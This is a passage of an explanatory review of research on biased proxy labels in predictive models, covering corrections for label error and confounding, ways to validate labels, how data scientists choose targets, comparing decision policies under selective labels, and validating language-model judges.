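Guerdan and colleagues say that constant error rates are an unreasonable assumption for the audit that opens their paper, where cost misses more illness in Black patients than in White ones. Ignoring such a difference can make the correction harmful. If α stays at 0.1 and β is 0.2 in one group and 0.4 in another, two patients with the same true risk of 0.5 have proxy risks of 0.45 and 0.35. Correcting both with the average β of 0.3 gives 0.58 and 0.42, which widens the gap between them from 10 percentage points to 17.

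Guerdan and colleagues recommend combining their method with existing corrections for error rates that vary by group. The R packages in *COMBO and COMMA* (2025) go further and let the error rates of a yes-or-no outcome depend on a person's features. That leaves more to estimate, which requires extra knowledge.

Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, take it from earlier research. Their main example is diabetes, which goes undiagnosed in an estimated 29% of uninsured Americans who have it and 16% of insured ones. They model severity as an unrecorded quantity and assume that uninsured people need worse symptoms to get a diagnosis. Their survey data included blood-sugar measurements, so they could check the results. A standard model trained on diagnoses underestimated everyone's risk, and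 adding insurance status made it less accurate. Their model came close to one trained on the true outcomes.

Diabetes is a favourable case because researchers had already measured how many people go undiagnosed. In a simulated example about crime and arrests, the model's predictions got worse when Mikhaeil and colleagues moved its starting assumptions away from the correct values. They doubt that anyone knows enough about real crime to centre the assumptions correctly. In that situation, they advise varying the unknown quantities to see how much the predictions change, which is more honest than reporting one corrected figure. But their examples leave out the effect of decisions, so their approach does not replace the 2023 method.

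In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) try to detect errors that differ by group. Using the same artificial audit data, they trained two models to predict cost, one without race and one with it. Adding race evened out the costs of Black and White patients with the same score but widened the gap in their chronic conditions. The model looks fairer when judged by cost, but it had only become better at predicting a biased label. They could see this only by treating chronic conditions as an unbiased label, and their approach always needs at least one such label.

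### Using several labels instead of anchors

Several labels together may reveal the truth even if no single one is trustworthy. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) uses three or more imperfect labels for each case, such as the answers of different language models, without any verified ones. The method assumes that the labels err independently among cases with the same true answer. Hospital records would often break this assumption. A patient who cannot get to a doctor will have low costs, few diagnoses and few prescriptions, so all three labels will be wrong together.

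Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration*, look instead for extra measurements that the source of the error cannot affect. For county reports of storm damage, they use satellite data on changes in land cover. They also tested their method on the Oregon and retraining data by adding an artificial bias to the outcomes, hospital spending and earnings. The method estimated a true bias of 10 as about 7.5 to 7.8 in the Oregon data and 6.5 to 7.6 in the retraining data. An agency relying on the Oregon estimates would leave about a quarter of the bias in place, although Vishnubhatla and colleagues call them accurate. The method also assumes that the error adds a constant amount, which doesn't suit a yes-or-no label.

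A correction that works well on average still leaves doubt about each person. In *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise*, Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested Natarajan's surrogate loss on five clinical datasets in which they had flipped some of the positive labels. On mortality data with 40% of positive labels flipped, the loss cut a simple model's error rate from 33.2% to 19.4%. But for 19.5% of patients, comparing the model's prediction with the recorded label still gave the wrong result about whether the prediction was correct. That is the share of patients whose labels were flipped, so no training method can lower it.

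Nagaraj and colleagues therefore try to find the doubtful cases. They generate many plausible versions of the true labels, train a model on each, and flag the people for whom mistakes are most likely. A hospital could leave those cases to a doctor. The method also depends on having the right error rates.

### Unrecorded reasons for past decisions

Guerdan and colleagues consider the absence of confounding their most demanding assumption. Suppose it fails for a group of patients with identical records. Half have severe symptoms that only the doctor sees and a 60% risk of a heart attack without the care programme. The other half have mild symptoms and a 20% risk, so the average risk without the programme is 40%. If doctors enrol 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones, the patients left out are mostly mild, and their heart attack rate is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20% = 24%, rather than 40%.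 Perfect labels would not correct this gap, and neither would weighting, because all the patients have the same features and so the same weight.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines this kind of problem in models that use heart tracings to predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. The label comes from a test, and whether a patient gets that test depends partly on clinical information the model never receives. Medical statisticians have studied the resulting error as "verification bias" since at least 1983.

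Guerdan and colleagues designed their experiments without confounding, so the results don't show how much accuracy the method would lose to it. They reply that ignoring the effects of decisions is an equally serious mistake. Their simulations support the claim that ignoring these effects causes errors, but a developer who models them from confounded records may only be replacing one error with another.

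## How to validate a model when the true outcome is not recorded

Developers usually test a model on held-out data, which are past cases they did not use to train it. This test cannot detect errors in the label, because the held-out labels contain the same errors. In the copy of the health-care audit's records, cost level did not match level of need for more than a third of patients. A model that predicted cost level perfectly would score 100% on held-out data and still be wrong about those patients' need.

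In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and colleagues therefore divide the work into measurement and prediction. During measurement, the developer builds a stand-in for the target outcome (written Ŷ*) from whatever the records contain:

Ŷ* = F_m[X, Z_r, D, Y]

Here F_m is the measurement model, which can use the features, past decisions and one or more proxy labels. Z_r is information that developers have but the finished model won't, such as race, which the law may bar a deployed model from using. In the prediction stage, the developer trains a second model to estimate Ŷ* from the features. Held-out data can test how well this second model predicts Ŷ*, but not how well Ŷ* matches Y*, because nobody recorded Y*.

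Every predictive model relies on a measurement model, even if its developer never thought about one. A developer who trains a model on cost without adjusting it assumes that cost and need are the same. Guerdan and colleagues found this assumption in five published methods for combining human and machine decisions. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues made a different assumption. They use the experts' decision as the label where experts consistently agree, and the recorded outcome elsewhere. This improves the label if the experts are right, but if they share a prejudice, the label will reflect it.

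### Five checks on the label

Guerdan and colleagues recommend five checks on the measurement model and advise developers to combine them. One comes from the social sciences, where researchers ask whether a measure is reliable (gives consistent results) and valid (captures the intended concept). Labels from human raters are often unreliable. For example, whether a comment is labeled toxic can depend on who rates it, the context, and the wording of the instructions. A reliable label can still be invalid. A hospital may record its bills without error, but the bills may not capture the concept the model is meant to predict. Judging validity requires knowledge of the field, and no score can settle a disagreement about it.

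Developers can also train a model on one proxy and test it against others, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with cost and chronic conditions. If the model predicts the other proxies well, that is some evidence for the label it was trained on. It should also fail to predict outcomes unrelated to the target. But proxies can share an error. A model trained on re-arrest for any offence may also predict re-arrest for violent offences, but both labels depend on whom the police arrest.

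A sensitivity analysis measures how wrong an assumption could be before a conclusion fails. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues developed one in 2020 for claims about fairness. Suppose that police re-arrest 20% of released defendants in each of two groups, and a court concludes that the groups reoffend equally often. If the police catch every reoffender in one group but miss one in five in the other, the true rates are 20% and 25%. The analysis does not show whether a detection gap that large is likely. Existing analyses also tend to vary one bias at a time, and Guerdan and colleagues call for ones that cover several.

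In a synthetic test, such as the group's own simulations, researchers know the target outcome and add the label errors themselves. The weakness is that they choose the errors, often to highlight the problem their method solves. For example, the max anchor assumption held by design in the group's simulations but failed on data from real people.

The "Oracle Test", which Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues proposed in 2018, needs no data. Developers imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and list the worries that remain. In Allegheny County, a perfect forecast of foster care would still include removals that the investigation caused, and would miss children who come to harm but never enter care. In bail decisions, a perfect forecast of reoffending would leave out the value of the defendant's freedom. The test takes little effort and could have exposed many of the problems that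 call screeners described. However, it covers only the worries people think of and does not measure how large each problem is.

### How data scientists choose labels

Data scientists tend to be less systematic. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, including Holstein and Wu, interviewed 15 data scientists in late 2023, eight in education and seven in health care. Participants described past projects and then worked through an invented task, such as choosing a label for patients' future "medical acuity".

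"Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making do with the materials at hand. The participants started with the data they had, tried a label, and changed it when something went wrong, whereas measurement textbooks teach researchers to start with a concept and then collect data to capture it. The participants weighed a label's validity against its predictive performance, its simplicity, the resources it required, and how easily it would transfer to other places.

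Participants were usually more flexible about validity than about predictive performance. Several had a fixed minimum for performance, and one used an AUC cutoff of 0.7 to decide whether to go ahead with a project. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. None had a comparable cutoff for validity, which can't be reduced to one number.

One participant wanted to predict health complications from diabetes and began with heart disease. When that proved hard to predict, the participant switched to kidney function, which was closely related to the biomarkers already in the model. The kidney model may have done well partly because its inputs overlapped with the definition of its label. The participant accepted this overlap because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but said it would matter more in a clinic.

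Another participant's model predicted coeliac disease test results with good accuracy. The participant then realised that doctors had tested only people who already looked ill, whereas the clinic wanted to use the model on everyone. The team could not find a way around this and dropped the project. Measuring the model's accuracy had not revealed the problem, which someone noticed only by thinking about how the records were created.

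Many participants used informal versions of the recommended checks. One compared the number of patients with a given diagnostic code to the disease's known prevalence, the same kind of outside knowledge as the base-rate anchor. Another used pupils' performance in an early software lesson as a proxy for reading ability and checked it against proper test scores from the few schools that had them. Comparing a proxy with a better measure gives stronger evidence than most developers can get.

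Other evidence was weaker. One participant defined students' "academic work ethic" as the gap between their actual grades and the grades their test scores predicted. As evidence for this measure, the participant had noticed that students with low values were more willing to copy homework. The values also correlated with whether students stayed enrolled and graduated. But illness or a part-time job could produce the same gap.

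Guerdan and colleagues want tools that make this improvisation more rigorous. They don't want to replace it with strict planning, because improvising sometimes leads to good solutions that nobody would have planned. They recruited a small sample from their own professional networks, so the study shows ways data scientists choose a label, but not how common each one is.

### An experiment on labels that are easy to predict

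The switch from heart disease to kidney function may reflect a general tendency to choose labels that are easy to predict. Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) tested for this tendency in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, with 48 students who had some training in machine learning. The students used survey data to choose a label for whether the COVID-19 pandemic had harmed a student's academic performance or, in another task, mental health. They could use any of ten yes-or-no survey answers, or join two of them with "or", which made 55 possible labels.

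Software trained a model on any label within moments and showed its sensitivity, the share of positive cases that it found. There were four versions of the software:

- no recommendations
- labels ranked by relevance to the goal, with a relevance score
- labels ranked by the model's performance
- labels ranked by both, with the relevance score shown.

A language model calculated relevance from the similarity between the label's wording and the goal. Each student did both tasks, using a different version for each, so 24 students used each version.

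Students who saw no relevance score chose labels that were easier to predict but less relevant. The differences in relevance were large, at more than one standard deviation. Without recommendations, students on average began with relevant labels and gradually moved towards ones with higher sensitivity. Students in every condition rated their final choice as "moderately relevant", so those who chose less relevant labels didn't seem to notice.

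Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they judged the results by the students' own comparisons of pairs of labels instead of by relevance scores. This suggests that relevance scores did not appear to help simply because they were also used to judge the results. A more serious problem is the abstract's claim that rapid iteration tends to "amplify" the bias towards performance. All four versions were fast, so the experiment cannot show the effect of speed. It does show that people choose more relevant labels when they see a relevance score as well as a performance score. Guo and colleagues also leave open whether experienced professionals would behave the same way.

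A relevance score of this kind might not have helped the hospital in the health-care audit, because it measures similarity of wording, and "future health-care costs" sounds close to "health-care needs". The auditors found the racial gap between costs and needs only when they compared the two in patients' records.

### Comparing a new policy with current decisions

Even with a good label, an organisation needs to know whether a model would improve on the decisions people already make. Selective labels make this question hard to answer. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for finding the range of answers consistent with the data.

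Suppose a hospital has 100 patients and learns whether a patient is sick only if it tests them. It wants to compare its current policy with a proposed one.

| Patients | Number | Sick |
|---|---|---|
| Both policies test | 30 | 12 |
| Only the old policy tests | 20 | 5 |
| Only the new policy tests | 10 | Unknown |
| Both policies decline | 40 | Unknown |

Testing a sick patient or declining to test a healthy one counts as a correct decision. The old policy made 17 correct decisions among the 50 patients it tested and between 0 and 50 among those it declined, so its accuracy is between 17% and 67%. The new policy would be right about 12 of the patients that both policies test and about the 15 healthy patients that only the old policy tests. It would also be right about 0 to 50 of the remaining patients, so its accuracy is between 27% and 77%. If the hospital calculates these two ranges separately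 and then subtracts, it can conclude only that the new policy is somewhere between 40 percentage points worse and 60 points better.

Those extremes are impossible. They assume that the 40 patients neither policy tests are healthy when the hospital scores one policy and sick when it scores the other. The policies make the same decision for these 40 patients, and for the 30 that both test, so neither group affects the difference in accuracy. Among the 20 patients that only the old policy tests, the new policy is correct for 15 and the old one for 5, a lead of 10. Among the 10 that only the new policy tests, the new policy could be correct for anywhere from 10 fewer to 10 more than the old one. The true difference is therefore between 0 and +20 points, so the new policy is at least as accurate.

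Accuracy treats a missed illness and an unnecessary test as equally bad. If a missed illness is ten times worse, the new policy's five missed patients count as much as 50 unnecessary tests, and its net benefit could be anything from −45 to +65 (counted in unnecessary tests avoided). Comparing the policies jointly still gives a narrower range than evaluating each separately, but the range no longer shows which policy is better. For some measures, joint comparison doesn't narrow the range at all. One example is the share of tested patients who are sick, because that share doesn't depend on the patients that both policies decline.

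An analyst can narrow the range further by assuming a limit on how much unrecorded information could have influenced past decisions. Guerdan and colleagues did this with the artificial copy of the health-care audit's data. They compared the hospital's enrolment decisions, which doctors had made with the algorithm's help, with a rule that used only predicted cost. They assumed that unrecorded information had changed a patient's odds of enrolment by a factor of at most 1.2.

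The hospital had enrolled only about 1% of patients, so too many outcomes were unknown to give a useful answer without strong assumptions. The researchers kept all 452 enrolled patients and a random 2,000 of the others, which raised the enrolment rate in the sample to about 18%. They looked at how often each policy was right to leave a patient out. In the joint comparison, the algorithm alone did worse than doctors with the algorithm in every group except White patients under 65. Separate ranges supported that conclusion only for patients aged 65 and over. The algorithm alone also did worse overall when turning away a sick patient counted ten times as much as enrolling a healthy one.

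The researchers call this an illustration rather than a conclusive assessment, and the altered enrolment rate alone is enough reason not to treat it as an assessment of the real hospital. The limit of 1.2 is also an assumption, and in their simulations the method's ranges could miss the true difference when unrecorded factors had more influence than the analyst allowed.

The method also assumes that recorded outcomes are correct. In the invented example, suppose that 3 of the 15 patients whom the old policy tested and found healthy were sick. The new policy's lead among those 20 patients drops from 10 to 4, and the overall range becomes −6 to +14, so the new policy might be worse. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't address measurement problems, and suggest that the idea of cancelling shared uncertainty might extend to them. An agency like Allegheny County has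 both label error and confounding. For now, the group has one method that corrects the first and another that allows for the second, but each assumes that the other problem is absent.

### Language models that grade other models

The 2023 framework left out generative models, but the group has since studied a similar problem with them. Developers often use one language model as a "judge" to rate another model's output for qualities such as helpfulness or toxicity. To check the judge, they collect several human ratings of each item, combine them into a single "gold label", and count how often the judge's rating matches that label.

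Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that more than one rating can be reasonable. For example, a comment could fairly count as toxic or not toxic, but people choose "not toxic" when they have to pick one, so that becomes the gold label. Judge A would accept either answer but picks "toxic" when forced to choose, while judge B would accept only "not toxic". Judge B agrees perfectly with the gold label, although judge A is closer to what people think.

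The proposed solution is to let raters select every answer they find reasonable, and to compare the judge with the pattern of those answers. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, the usual approach selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with the new one. A developer could therefore choose a poor judge because of how the rating form was designed.

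The paper's first version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), shows how close this problem is to that of proxy labels. It separates real differences of opinion from careless errors and from the effect of having to pick one answer. The probabilities of each careless error play the same role as α and β, and the model again assumes they are the same for everyone, here all raters of a given item. An evaluator who has only forced choices needs outside knowledge to infer what raters found reasonable, just as a hospital needs anchors to infer disease from diagnoses.

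Another problem is that the people who rate a system may differ from those who will use it, and some raters drop out along the way. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, supplement human ratings with "persona" ratings, which a language model produces when told to answer as a person of a certain age, background or expertise. The method has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict human ratings from persona ratings and the characteristics of the rater and the item.
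2. Average its predictions over the people and items that the evaluator cares about.
3. Measure its errors on the available human ratings, weight them to match that target group, and add the average error to the result.

For example, if the average prediction is 3.0 and human ratings exceed the predictions by a weighted average of 0.2, the estimate is 3.2. If the predictions are right on average for every kind of case, the correction is close to zero whatever the weights. If the predictions are wrong but the weights are right, the correction removes the error. "Doubly robust" refers to this protection against errors in either the predictions or the weights, though formally the product of the two errors must shrink fast enough as the data grow.

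The researchers tested how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true average rating. With a sound method, it should do so about 95% of the time. The table shows averages across different amounts of bias and qualities of persona rating. RePPI is an existing method that combines human and machine ratings but does not correct for skewed samples.

| Method | Invented data | PRISM conversations | DICES conversations |
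|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Persona ratings alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RePPI | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust | 100% | 93% | 86% |

The new method's intervals were somewhat wider than RePPI's, which explains part of its advantage, but its estimates were also closer to the truth in all three datasets. The DICES result is the most informative because those conversations have real human ratings. The PRISM test used GPT-5 ratings in place of human ones. The researchers also created most of the persona ratings by adding errors to the ratings they treated as human. When they used real persona ratings from several language models on DICES, the new method again did better than RePPI.

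These weights, like those in the group's 2023 correction method, can adjust only for recorded characteristics, so they cannot correct for raters who drop out because of, for example, an unrecorded bad experience with the subject of a conversation.

Evaluators of language models can pay people for more ratings and measure directly how far the persona ratings are off. Hospitals and child-welfare agencies lack this option. For example, no record of medical need exists to compare with cost. Collecting more human ratings works if the target is people's opinion of an answer, but if the target is whether the answer would harm someone, the human rating is itself a proxy label and the evaluator again has to check a measurement model.
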